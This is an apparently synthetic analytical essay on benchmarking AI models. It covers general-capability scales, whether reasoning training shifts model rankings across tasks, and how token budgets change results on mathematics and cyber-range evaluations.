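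Real tables are less extreme, but Epoch AI warns of the problem in its own data. The models with results on METR's time-horizon tasks range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks. An evaluator choosing among this year's models needs the correlation among models released within a short period, which is likely to be lower than 0.73.

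### What the second factors separate

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a second dimension in the data behind the ECI. It uses benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and fills each missing score with an average from the five most similar models. The first component explains about half of the variance, and its main weights are all positive and similar in size. That share is lower than in the other studies, but the figures are hard to compare because Epoch AI's benchmarks cover a wider range of tasks, from science questions to computer games and desktop computer use. In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline and the rest looked like noise.

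The second component gives positive weights to agent tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, and negative weights to video understanding, a visual physics test and the hardest problems of FrontierMath. The five models at the positive end are all Anthropic's, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness": two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The five at the negative end are all OpenAI's: GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of GPT-4o.

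Both ends of the component mix reasoning models with others. GPT-5 and o4-mini are at the negative end with GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. The positive end includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has extended reasoning, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does not. The component fits a difference between two companies' priorities much better than a difference in training method.

This is weak evidence against a reasoning dimension, though, because the method removes one of the best ways to detect it. Epoch AI combines a model's results from different reasoning settings into one row, keeping the best score on each benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet thus appears once, although extended reasoning raises its general score. If reasoning raised its mathematics score a lot and its factual recall very little, the combined row would not show the difference. Filling in a model's missing scores with the average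 from similar models may hide further differences.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a second dimension that improves predictions. Their May 2026 table covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 scores filling 23.3% of the cells. When they used matrix completion to predict hidden scores, the error was smallest at rank 2 and rose at higher ranks. They also computed components for blocks of the table with no missing scores. In a block of 42 models and 4 benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90.4% of the variance and the first two for 97.6%. In a block of 11 models and 7 benchmarks, the shares were 78.2% and 91.2%.

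The blocks are weaker evidence than the predictions. Four benchmarks can have at most four components, so it is unsurprising that two are enough. The block with the most benchmarks has 13, but only 6 models. The same table shows a correlation of 0.99 between a test of professional office work and a test of web search, but only five models, all near the frontier, have scores on both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that with so few models, nearly any two benchmarks would correlate.

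To interpret the two dimensions, they filled in the whole table and computed its components. The first component orders the models by general strength, from GPT-5.5 at the top to Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, at the bottom. The second has coding and long documents at one end and mathematics contests and web search at the other. CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, is among the five most extreme benchmarks at the mathematics end. This suggests that a cyber ranking could differ systematically from the general one, which matters for choosing which models to test.

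But the departure does not follow reasoning training. The five most extreme models at the mathematics end include GPT-5.4, which is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.1 nano and Ministral 8B, which are not. The coding end includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, which can reason at length, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, which do not. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the component as a split between domains. They also cite work that relates it to preparation, meaning how much a model has been trained on the kind of task in a benchmark.

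The second component may also partly reflect a split between older and newer benchmarks, with contests from 2026 at one end and several established programming tests at the other. Developers tend to report different benchmarks for newer models than for older ones, so few models have scores at both ends. Predictions make up more than three quarters of the completed table, and the second component depends on them far more than the first does. As in Epoch AI's analysis, each model has only one row, usually for the reasoning setting its developer prefers, so the table cannot show what changes when the same model reasons for longer.

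### Whether two dimensions are enough for newer models

If reasoning training had created an entirely new pattern of strengths, older models' scores would predict newer models' scores poorly. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this by setting aside the newest 17 models and predicting the rest of each one's scores from the older models and two thirds of its own scores. Rank 2 again gave the smallest error when they converted percentages to a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, as the ECI formula does. On the original percentages, ranks 1, 2 and 3 did about equally well.

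The study labels all 17 of these models as reasoning models, but it also labels 34 of the other 67 that way. The test shows that the 2025 pattern continued into 2026, but not that it held when reasoning training was introduced, because the older part of the table already included many reasoning models.

A second test comes closer. It covers 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November, and it predicts each one's scores using only models released before it. For the earliest of the 27, the table held very few reasoning models. The median error was 9.2 percentage points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten. These figures somewhat understate the error, because the known scores count as predictions with zero error. Still, five scores were usually enough to place a new model approximately, which would be surprising if reasoning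 training had thoroughly rearranged models' strengths.

A smaller rearrangement could easily go unnoticed. A typical error of 5 points could hide a shift among reasoning models as a group on particular tests, and a median across many benchmarks is little evidence about the few where the shift might be large. The method also adapts to each new model by using its known scores to estimate two numbers besides its average score. If those two numbers could capture an unusual profile shared by reasoning models, the predictions would be good even though a ranking by general capability alone would be wrong.

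In a separate analysis, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that reasoning models were easier to predict than others. This may have little to do with reasoning training. Stronger models and models that had similar models in the table were also easier to predict, and most reasoning models are strong and have many similar models there. The finding may therefore not be good evidence against the idea that reasoning models have irregular profiles.

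For an evaluator, the order of the models matters more than the size of the errors. With half of each model's scores hidden, the completed table put 83.8% of model pairs in the right order on a given benchmark, and 92.1% of pairs at least 5 points apart. It was less reliable at the top, where the predicted top 10% of models on a benchmark typically contained 72.4% of the true top 10%, even though the visible half of the scores needed no prediction. An evaluator who tested only the predicted leaders would typically have missed more than a quarter of the true leaders, even though the method uses more than one number per model.

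### Four abilities instead of one

A September 2026 version of the ECI replaces the single capability C with four capabilities. Each benchmark has a weight for each capability, and the predicted score depends on the weighted sum of a model's capabilities minus the benchmark's difficulty. Strength in one capability can therefore make up for weakness in another. This version also accounts for guessing, so the predicted score on a multiple-choice test with four options cannot fall below 25%.

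Its four abilities are abstract puzzle solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agent tasks, and older question-answering tests. This version predicts scores left out of the fit much better than a version with one ability. However, the table also includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, so the improvement does not measure how AI models differ from each other. Most people find the visual puzzles easy and do badly on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single scale cannot represent both patterns, so including people would make more than one ability necessary even if one ability explained all the AI models' scores.

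The count of four abilities is also much less certain than it looks. Only 6% of the cells contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores to estimate four abilities from. When the researchers fitted the formula without assumptions about who should do better, repeated runs gave different sets of abilities. They then required experts to be at least as good as less skilled people at everything and assumed, less strictly, that each new model in a family improves on the last. With both assumptions, the runs agreed on the four abilities, but four of the ten runs still reached a second solution that placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently. With three abilities, the runs disagreed even under the same assumptions.

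Abilities rise together partly because steady improvement is assumed, which is another form of the release-date problem. The older question-answering ability has a similar flaw. Nobody had run the benchmarks that define it most clearly on models released after mid-2024, so it mostly reflects when each test was popular, and its values for current models come from the assumptions.

This analysis treats each reasoning setting as a separate test-taker, which gave a reasoning dimension a better chance of appearing than in analyses that keep one row per model. Even so, the FrontierMath problems share an ability with science questions and multiple-choice tests of weapons-related knowledge, many of which reward recall. If reasoning training had mainly improved step-by-step problem solving and left factual recall behind, we might expect the two to form separate abilities. But with about six scores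 per test-taker, there may be too little data to separate them.

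## Which tasks gained from reasoning training and which did not

Comparing models before and after reasoning training shows its effect more directly than comparing finished models, which also differ in size, age and developer. In these before-and-after comparisons, the gains were large in mathematics and programming, but small or absent in creative writing and on some tests of specialist knowledge.

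### Gains measured in training compute

Gains in percentage points depend on a benchmark's slope and difficulty, so they are a poor measure of how much reasoning training helped. In 2025 Epoch AI instead estimated how much more pretraining an ordinary model would have needed to reach a reasoning model's score. This ratio is the compute-equivalent gain, and the calculation has five steps:

1. Collect the training compute and benchmark scores of a series of models from one developer, such as OpenAI's GPT models.
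2. Fit an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score for any amount of training compute.
3. Choose a reasoning model and the ordinary model it probably grew out of, such as o1 and GPT-4o.
4. Find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
5. Divide that amount by the compute that went into the ordinary model.

Suppose an ordinary model took 10 units of compute and its reasoning version scores 75%. If the curve reaches 75% at 90 units, the compute-equivalent gain is 9.

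Epoch AI estimated that o1's gain over GPT-4o on the science questions of GPQA Diamond was equivalent to using about 10 times more training compute. Its estimates for other OpenAI models on two sets of competition mathematics, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, were also around 10. The estimates for the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet were around 10 too, but with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones, so a gain near 10 would be much larger than the increase in compute.

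If reasoning training only moved a model up the general scale, as more pretraining does, the compute-equivalent gain would be roughly the same on every benchmark. Evidence against a one-factor ordering would therefore come from how much the gain varies between benchmarks, not from its size. With a reasoning budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond, but the estimates are so uncertain that this is only weak evidence. The pattern also differed between companies, with OpenAI's models gaining more on Mock AIME than on MATH level 5 and Anthropic's doing the reverse.

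Epoch AI also made a simpler comparison, between the reasoning models' average score and the ordinary models' average score on each benchmark for which it had results from such pairs. The reasoning models' average was essentially no higher on about 10% of the benchmarks, and more than 5 percentage points higher on most of the others.

The benchmarks with no improvement are the most informative. If a single ability rises, scores can improve by very different amounts, but they should all improve somewhat unless a benchmark is far too easy or far too hard for both models.

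Reasoning models barely stood out on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, or on Lech Mazur's Writing benchmark, which tests whether it can write coherent and engaging fiction. OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview was little better than GPT-4o at personal writing and text editing. One possible explanation is that a program can check a mathematical answer but not a story, so mathematics gives a clearer training signal. Developers also worked harder on mathematics, and GeoBench may depend mainly on how well a model handles images.

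These explanations do not fit every case. Reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, which also uses images. On AidanBench, a test of creative open-ended answers, o1 and two versions of o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, which had a reputation for good writing and probably took more training compute. Epoch AI thinks that the explanations are probably right in general but that it is hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a given benchmark.

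It also describes several parts of its own method as "quite suspicious". The main problem is that reasoning models write much more. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20. The training and the longer reasoning seem to have contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would be roughly threefold from each. A different token budget would change both the total gain and each one's share of it.

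The curve may also understate the gain from reasoning, because it attributes all progress between ordinary models to compute, although some came from better pretraining methods. There are few data points, and some models may have seen the test questions during training. The pairs are partly guesswork, because o3 may have been built on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more than its reasoning training.

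Another problem with the 10% figure is that most benchmarks have short answers that a program can check, and reasoning models do best on those. The share of real tasks that gained little could therefore be well above 10%.

### Close pairs on the ECI

Instead of fitting a curve to training compute, an evaluator can look up the general scores of two closely related models. Epoch AI's data from September 2026 include four useful pairs:

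| Ordinary model | ECI (90% interval) | Reasoning model | ECI (90% interval) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 (128.6–135.6) | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 (135.4–141.0) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 (142.7–147.6) | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 140.6 (137.4–142.4) | Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 (143.6–147.5) | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.4 (125.0–131.2) | o1 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | 13.3 |

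The intervals do not overlap in any row, so the reasoning models are almost certainly better overall. By itself, this is only a move up the general scale. But a pair also makes it easy to check whether a particular test gained more or less than the general score predicts. In the ECI formula with a group shift d, the test's difficulty is the same for both models and cancels out:

d = (change in log-odds) − a × (change in ECI)

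The log-odds of a score p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and a is the test's slope. Suppose V3 scores 30% on a chemistry test with a slope of 0.15. R1's ECI is 6.6 points higher, so its predicted score is 54%. If R1 actually scores 40%, then d is −0.55. Its chemistry score has improved, but by less than half the predicted amount. One such result could easily be noise, but the same shift in several pairs would be hard to dismiss.

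None of the pairs isolates reasoning training. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier version of R1. V3 therefore already had some of the benefit of reasoning training, so comparing it with R1 probably understates the effect. R1 also had ordinary fine-tuning that V3 lacked. The size of the gap also depends on which version of V3 is used. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 has an ECI of 137.1, only 2.6 points below the original R1, and their intervals overlap.

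The Qwen models came out on the same day and share a name and size, but it is unclear how much reasoning training the Instruct version had. For simplicity, Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as a reasoning model. That includes both Qwen models and both Kimi models, so the label does not distinguish the models within either pair. GPT-4o is only the likely predecessor of o1, and other improvements may account for some of the 13 points between them.

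### Training on one subject and testing on others

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by training a model themselves. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one pretrained model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy was trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate step-by-step solutions that a larger model had written. Another was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the right final answer. They tested the copies on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions in a conversation.

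| Average score (%) | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The 51.0 is the average of the four published scores. The study's own table prints 60.0.)

Both methods roughly doubled the mathematics score. Reinforcement learning also improved the score on tasks that need little reasoning, while fine-tuning cut it by more than half. Fine-tuning had changed the model's language well outside mathematics. When asked for a resignation email, the fine-tuned copy produced words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", as if it were solving a problem. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast in more than 20 published models, where the training method predicted transfer better than size or architecture did.

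The label "reasoning model" covers both models trained with reinforcement learning and models that were only fine-tuned, such as DeepSeek's smaller R1 models. This matters when choosing which models to test. If the smaller models' strengths differ from R1's, a group shift that an evaluator measured on R1 may be wrong for them.

The gains on other reasoning tasks were uneven. More than half of the average gain came from ACPBench, a planning test on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. A copy of the model trained on solutions without long reasoning scored even higher, at 69.3%, so the original model may just have been bad at giving answers in the required format. Without ACPBench, reinforcement learning raised the average by about 10 points, compared with 26 in mathematics. Scores rose by 15 points on GPQA Diamond and 11 in programming, but by less than 3 on HeadQA, a test of medical questions.

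Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 open-weight models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and fields such as medicine, law and finance. Models trained in mathematics or programming gained an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in programming, but lost 0.3 in the other fields. Results outside a model's training subjects varied widely, with one model losing 28 points and another gaining 24.

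In their own experiment, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on 40,000 problems each. The copy trained on mathematics improved in mathematics and programming but got worse in other fields. The copy trained on programming also got worse in those fields. The copy trained on questions from the other fields improved in mathematics but got worse on its own kind of question. Reasoning training may need problems with exact steps, or small models may lack the knowledge the other fields require.

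The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that gains in mathematics carried over to programming, and that performance on medical questions improved little or not at all. Their starting models also differed. The small model in *Breaking Barriers* was one of DeepSeek's distilled models, which had already learned to reason at length, so it had less to gain from further training. Qwen3-14B-Base had only been pretrained, so its gains may partly come from learning to answer questions properly.

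Neither study gives much evidence about tasks without a checkable answer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the training problems from the effect of the reward. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, with the same algorithm. The prompts were mathematics problems, questions from many subjects or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from a program or small model that checked the final answer, or from a reward model trained on human preferences to judge the whole response.

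Training on mathematics with checked answers raised the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training problems included almost no programming. It improved open-ended conversation much less than chat training did. On AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges the answers, the original model won 4% of comparisons, the copy trained on mathematics won 30%, and the copy trained on chat requests with the reward model won 61%. Training on checked questions from many subjects raised the figure to only 35%. An existing model trained on 46 times as many such questions won 30%.

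The chat-trained copy also nearly matched the mathematics-trained one in mathematics and programming, without ever seeing a reference answer. Training on checkable tasks transferred less well to conversation, bringing only about half of the available improvement on AlpacaEval 2.

On GPQA Diamond, the copy trained on mathematics scored 43.4%, the same as before, while Huan and colleagues' larger model gained 15 points. Answer length may explain some of the difference, because Yin and colleagues limited answers during training to 3,072 tokens, about a third of what R1 used on an average competition problem. Their results are therefore better evidence about what models learn from different rewards than about long reasoning.

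### Ability profiles

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), describes models by the demands they can meet rather than by their scores on whole benchmarks. Its method, ADeLe, rates the demands of each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. To isolate each scale, the calculation for each level leaves out questions that demand more than that level on any other scale.

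In a 2025 preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues measured 15 models this way. Knowledge abilities depended mainly on a model's size. The reasoning models (o1, o1-mini and four of DeepSeek's distilled models) stood out in quantitative and logical reasoning, in identifying relevant information and, less expectedly, in understanding what other people know and believe. Zhou and colleagues warn that this last result rests on only about 300 questions.

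For example, one of the distilled models, with 14 billion parameters, scored 61.8% on a set of olympiad mathematics problems and 59.1% on GPQA, although GPQA demands less reasoning. Its limited knowledge of natural and applied science held it back on GPQA. Gaps in knowledge could also hold back a small reasoning model on a biology or chemistry test.

The same model answered 69.8% of all the questions correctly, while Llama 3.1 405B, a non-reasoning model with almost 30 times as many parameters, answered 68.3%. The general pattern suggests that the small model is stronger in reasoning and the large one in knowledge, so their scores could be far apart on a test that mainly needs one of these, even though their total scores are close.

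The comparison does not isolate reasoning training either, because the distilled models are based on Qwen models and the sample includes no ordinary Qwen model. Some of their advantage in reasoning may therefore come from Qwen's pretraining. The newest models in the sample date from January 2025. Developers have since applied reasoning training to models much larger than the distilled ones, and these larger models can have both strengths.

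### One ability or many

Benchmark scores may rise together because every task draws on one underlying ability, so improving it raises all the scores. Or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time, by training each new model on more text, code, mathematics and office work. Similarly, students' marks could be correlated across subjects because some students learn faster or because some schools teach every subject better. An exam in a subject that no school teaches would help distinguish these two explanations.

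For language models, a dangerous task that no developer trained on would be such an exam. Suppose one model scores 30% on it, the test's slope is 0.15, and the next model's ECI is 10 points higher. If there is one ability, the next model should score about 66%. If there are many, it might still score 30%, because its developer improved other things. A later model could then score well above its predicted score because its developer included similar tasks in training. An evaluator could trust the general ranking if there is one ability, but would otherwise need to know what each model was trained on.

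Correlations between existing benchmarks cannot settle which explanation is right, because both predict them. Factor analysis can also miss abilities, as the ADeLe Team points out in an essay promoting its own approach. An ability that nearly all models of a generation have, or nearly all lack, explains none of the differences between them and so does not appear as a factor. A skill that no developer has trained could well be missing from every model in the table.

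The transfer experiments are better evidence because they train models on only one kind of task. Mathematics training raised programming scores but not medical or legal scores. The programming gain is evidence against a separate ability for every task, and the lack of medical and legal gains is evidence against a single ability. The results fit a moderate version of the many-abilities explanation, in which a few broad abilities each help with tasks that need similar steps.

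Medical questions may have gained little from reasoning training because the models lacked the facts, and more reasoning cannot supply a fact that a model never learned. Someone who believes in a single ability could therefore argue that the training did improve it. Even so, if performance depends on both reasoning and stored knowledge, and training can raise one without the other, a single score will misrank models on tests that rely mostly on one of them.

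The results are less certain to apply to leading models. The controlled experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and developers of leading models train them on many subjects at once. Such broad training might produce a more general ability, or it might only leave fewer tasks untrained. Among the published models that Hu and colleagues compared, larger ones did not transfer better. As size increased, gains grew more in the subjects the models were trained on than in other subjects.

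If the pattern holds for leading models, reasoning training should help most on those untrained dangerous tasks that resemble mathematics or programming, with exact steps and a clear sign of success. Finding a software flaw fits that description much better than troubleshooting a laboratory procedure or persuading a stranger. We would expect reasoning models to do at least as well on cyber tests as their general scores predict, and somewhat worse than predicted on tests of biological knowledge and persuasion, unless their developers had trained them for those too.

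## How token budgets change the order of models

An agent working on a cyber test can use from a few thousand to a hundred million tokens. A reasoning model's surprisingly high cyber score may therefore reflect either a particular strength in cyber tasks or just a large token budget.

Evaluators can separate the two by plotting a model's score against the tokens it has spent. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, built such curves in three steps:

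1. Run the model several times on each task with a very large budget.
2. For each successful run, record how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded.
3. For any smaller budget, count the share of runs that had already succeeded by that point.

On many tests, each tenfold increase in tokens adds roughly the same number of percentage points over a wide range. Suppose model A scores 20% at 1 million tokens and gains 5 points per tenfold increase, while model B scores 10% and gains 15:

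| Token budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 10% |
| 10 million | 25% | 25% |
| 100 million | 30% | 40% |

The order of the two models changed even though their abilities did not, so a ranking of them is incomplete unless it states the budget. If B is a reasoning model and A a non-reasoning model with the same general score, the group shift d is −0.81 at 1 million tokens, zero at 10 million and +0.44 at 100 million. Depending on the budget, an evaluator could correctly report that reasoning models do worse than expected, as expected or better than expected.

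### Crossings between real models

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, found that the ranking of four open-weight models changed with the token limit, which they varied from 64 to 4,096. On school mathematics problems with a limit of 256 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B, a non-reasoning model, scored 62.4% and OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B scored 48.6%. At 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS had the highest score of the four, 92.3%. On competition mathematics, Llama led GPT-OSS by 49.4% to 30.0% at 512 tokens and was slightly behind at 4,096, although that gap could easily be chance.

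Some of these reversals happen because a model runs out of tokens before it gives an answer. Even with 4,096 tokens, the reasoning model Qwen3 32B failed to finish 59.7% of the graduate-level science questions, while Llama failed to finish only 0.5%. On competition mathematics at the same limit, GPT-OSS had the highest score overall, but Qwen was best on the problems that all four models finished. Those problems are probably easier than average, so the second comparison is also biased. Still, the model that scores highest under a token limit may not be the one that would score highest with enough tokens to finish.

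Models that normally use more tokens lose the most from a tight limit. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) applies caps of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to six models that had answered mathematics problems without a fixed limit. Their average answer length ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini 3 Flash to 18,099 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. A model's loss under a cap depended more on its normal token use than on its accuracy without a cap.

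### Larger budgets on cyber tests

Cyber tasks need far more tokens than mathematics problems because agents run commands, read the output and try again. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published a study of how models perform on cyber tasks when given these larger budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* compares leading models from before November 2025 with models released during that month, using parts of the two organisations' private test collections. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result. AISI also used software that condensed the earlier part of a long attempt so the model could continue.

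Both groups of models did better with larger budgets, but the newer models gained more and made good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. The average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate exact success rates and that it cannot fully separate the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software.

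The steady gains probably occur because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* analyzed 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks and found that a task that takes a person 10 times as long needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. If a test's tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from minutes to many hours, each tenfold increase in budget brings a similar number of additional tasks within reach.

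AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports a similar pattern from tests of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The tests used two cyber ranges, one simulating a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of tokens, with no plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model.

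Newer models also did better at the same budget. With 10 million tokens on the corporate range, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. On the industrial range, even the newest models tested averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps. Later models have gone much further, and a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has completed both ranges. No model completed the corporate range with a budget below 30 million tokens.

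The straight line does not continue forever. McFadyen and colleagues examined five models' curves on the corporate range, and two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5's and Mythos Preview's, had flattened before 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains why the institute caps its time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens and says that recent models "disproportionately benefit from higher token limits". This differs from the crossing of A and B. If the newer model already leads at 10 million tokens and gains more from extra tokens than the older one, a larger budget widens its lead without changing the order. A low budget would then make the strongest models look closer to the rest than they are, but an evaluator who tests the top five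 would still pick the same five.

### Unequal gains from a single ability

Unequal gains from extra tokens do not by themselves require a second ability. The ECI formula can include the budget as one more term:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a(C − D) + kt)))

Here t is the number of tenfold increases above a reference budget, such as 1 million tokens, and k is the benefit of each increase. If k is the same for every model, extra tokens have the same effect as an easier test and never change the order. Stronger models can still gain more percentage points. With k at 0.8 for both models, raising the budget from 1 million to 100 million tokens takes one from 5% to 20%, a gain of 15 points, and the other from 27% to 65%, a gain of 38.

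AISI's remark about recent models is therefore compatible with a one-factor ordering, but the crossing example is not. That example would require k to average about 0.27 for A and 0.90 for B between 1 million and 100 million tokens. Token use is a second dimension only if k differs between models with the same general capability.

McFadyen and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how the gains vary. They ran six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks, and added AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. They compared how many points each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens. On the cyber tasks, the newer of two models almost always gained more. The newer model also gained more in 12 of 15 pairs on each of FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but in only 8 of 15 on Humanity's Last Exam and 7 of 15 on HealthBench, a set of medical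 conversations, about what chance would give. All six models had stopped improving on HealthBench by 16,000 tokens.

A larger budget therefore helps newer models most on tasks where they can try something, check it and correct it. If the ability to use tokens well is a separate dimension, it should matter a lot on cyber tasks and hard mathematics, and hardly at all on medical questions. But these figures are in percentage points, so they can't show whether k differs among equally capable models.

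### Whether the second dimension is only a budget effect

Reasoning models may look different only because they use more tokens, in which case equal budgets would remove the difference. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*. They cut off reasoning models mid-reasoning and made them answer immediately. With earlier cutoffs, accuracy fell to about the level of non-reasoning models. With very little computation, a non-reasoning model could even be the better choice.

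But giving ordinary models more tokens did not close the gap. Wang and colleagues let Llama 3.3 70B answer each question up to 256 times and tried several ways of combining or revising the answers. It still did worse than a Llama 70B model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. This is hard to explain by the number of tokens alone, because taking tokens away from a reasoning model does close the gap.

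One objection is that 256 short answers are not equivalent to one long chain of thought. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes extending one line of reasoning from sampling many complete answers and from searching among partial ones, and warns against treating them as one interchangeable "budget". Voting also helps only if the right answer is already common among the samples. On a capture-the-flag task, though, one success in 256 attempts is enough because a program can recognise the flag. Ordinary models might therefore catch up more on cyber tests than they did on the mathematics and science questions Wang and colleagues used.

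McFadyen and colleagues' results support the same conclusion as the comparison with Llama. From the oldest to the newest of the ten models on AISI's cyber tasks, the number of output tokens needed for a task that the model could solve fell to about a quarter. An older model could make up that difference with four times the budget, but the newest model was also about 49 percentage points more likely to solve a task of average difficulty at all, meaning in at least two of its five attempts. The older models had budgets of 50 million tokens, which was plenty to show the same ability if they had it.

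Models therefore really do differ in how they use tokens, and equal budgets will not remove these differences. The differences may still reflect the same general ability that the ECI measures. McFadyen and colleagues studied only reasoning models, and the newer ones are generally stronger at most things, so the study can't show whether a reasoning model uses tokens better than a non-reasoning model with the same general score. The averages could hide such a difference, since AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test collection.

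### Equal tokens and equal cost

The direct test is to compare whole curves across token budgets for reasoning and non-reasoning models with similar general scores. If the reasoning models have no advantage at any budget when both groups get the same number of tokens, the original advantage came from the difference in budgets. If the advantage stays about the same size in log-odds at every budget, it is an ordinary group shift. If it grows with the budget, the two groups have different values of k, and a single correction for reasoning models would be wrong at most budgets.

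For evaluators who can't measure a full curve of score against expenditure, METR (2026) lists simpler measures, including the score at a fixed expenditure and the expenditure needed to reach a fixed score. Expenditure can be measured in tokens or money, and the choice can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A's tokens cost $1 per million and model B's cost $10. With $100 per task, A can use 100 million tokens and scores 30%, while B can use 10 million and scores 25%. B overtakes A only when the budget exceeds about $316 per task, but if both models get the same number of tokens, B is ahead from 10 million tokens onwards.

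*APEX-Accounting* (2026) tests five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same budgets of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per accounting task. Larger budgets raised scores by very different amounts, with the greatest gains for models with expensive tokens, such as Fable 5, which could afford very few at the lower budgets. An evaluator could mistake this effect of price for a sign that these models use long reasoning better.

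Comparing models at equal token budgets better shows what training changed. Comparing them at equal cost is closer to what an attacker faces, but the order of models can then change whenever a developer changes its prices. An evaluator choosing models to test should compare them both ways and include budgets that a well-funded attacker could afford.

Even when models get the same total number of tokens, their comparison also depends on how they may use them. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that shared the same number of tokens. On Terminal-Bench, the newer model benefited more from the split in only 2 of 15 pairs. The gap between generations will therefore tend to be smaller on a test that splits its budget into many short attempts than on one that allows a single long attempt. Feedback also affects how much a larger budget helps. On Humanity's Last Exam,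 raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 15.5 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when they did not.

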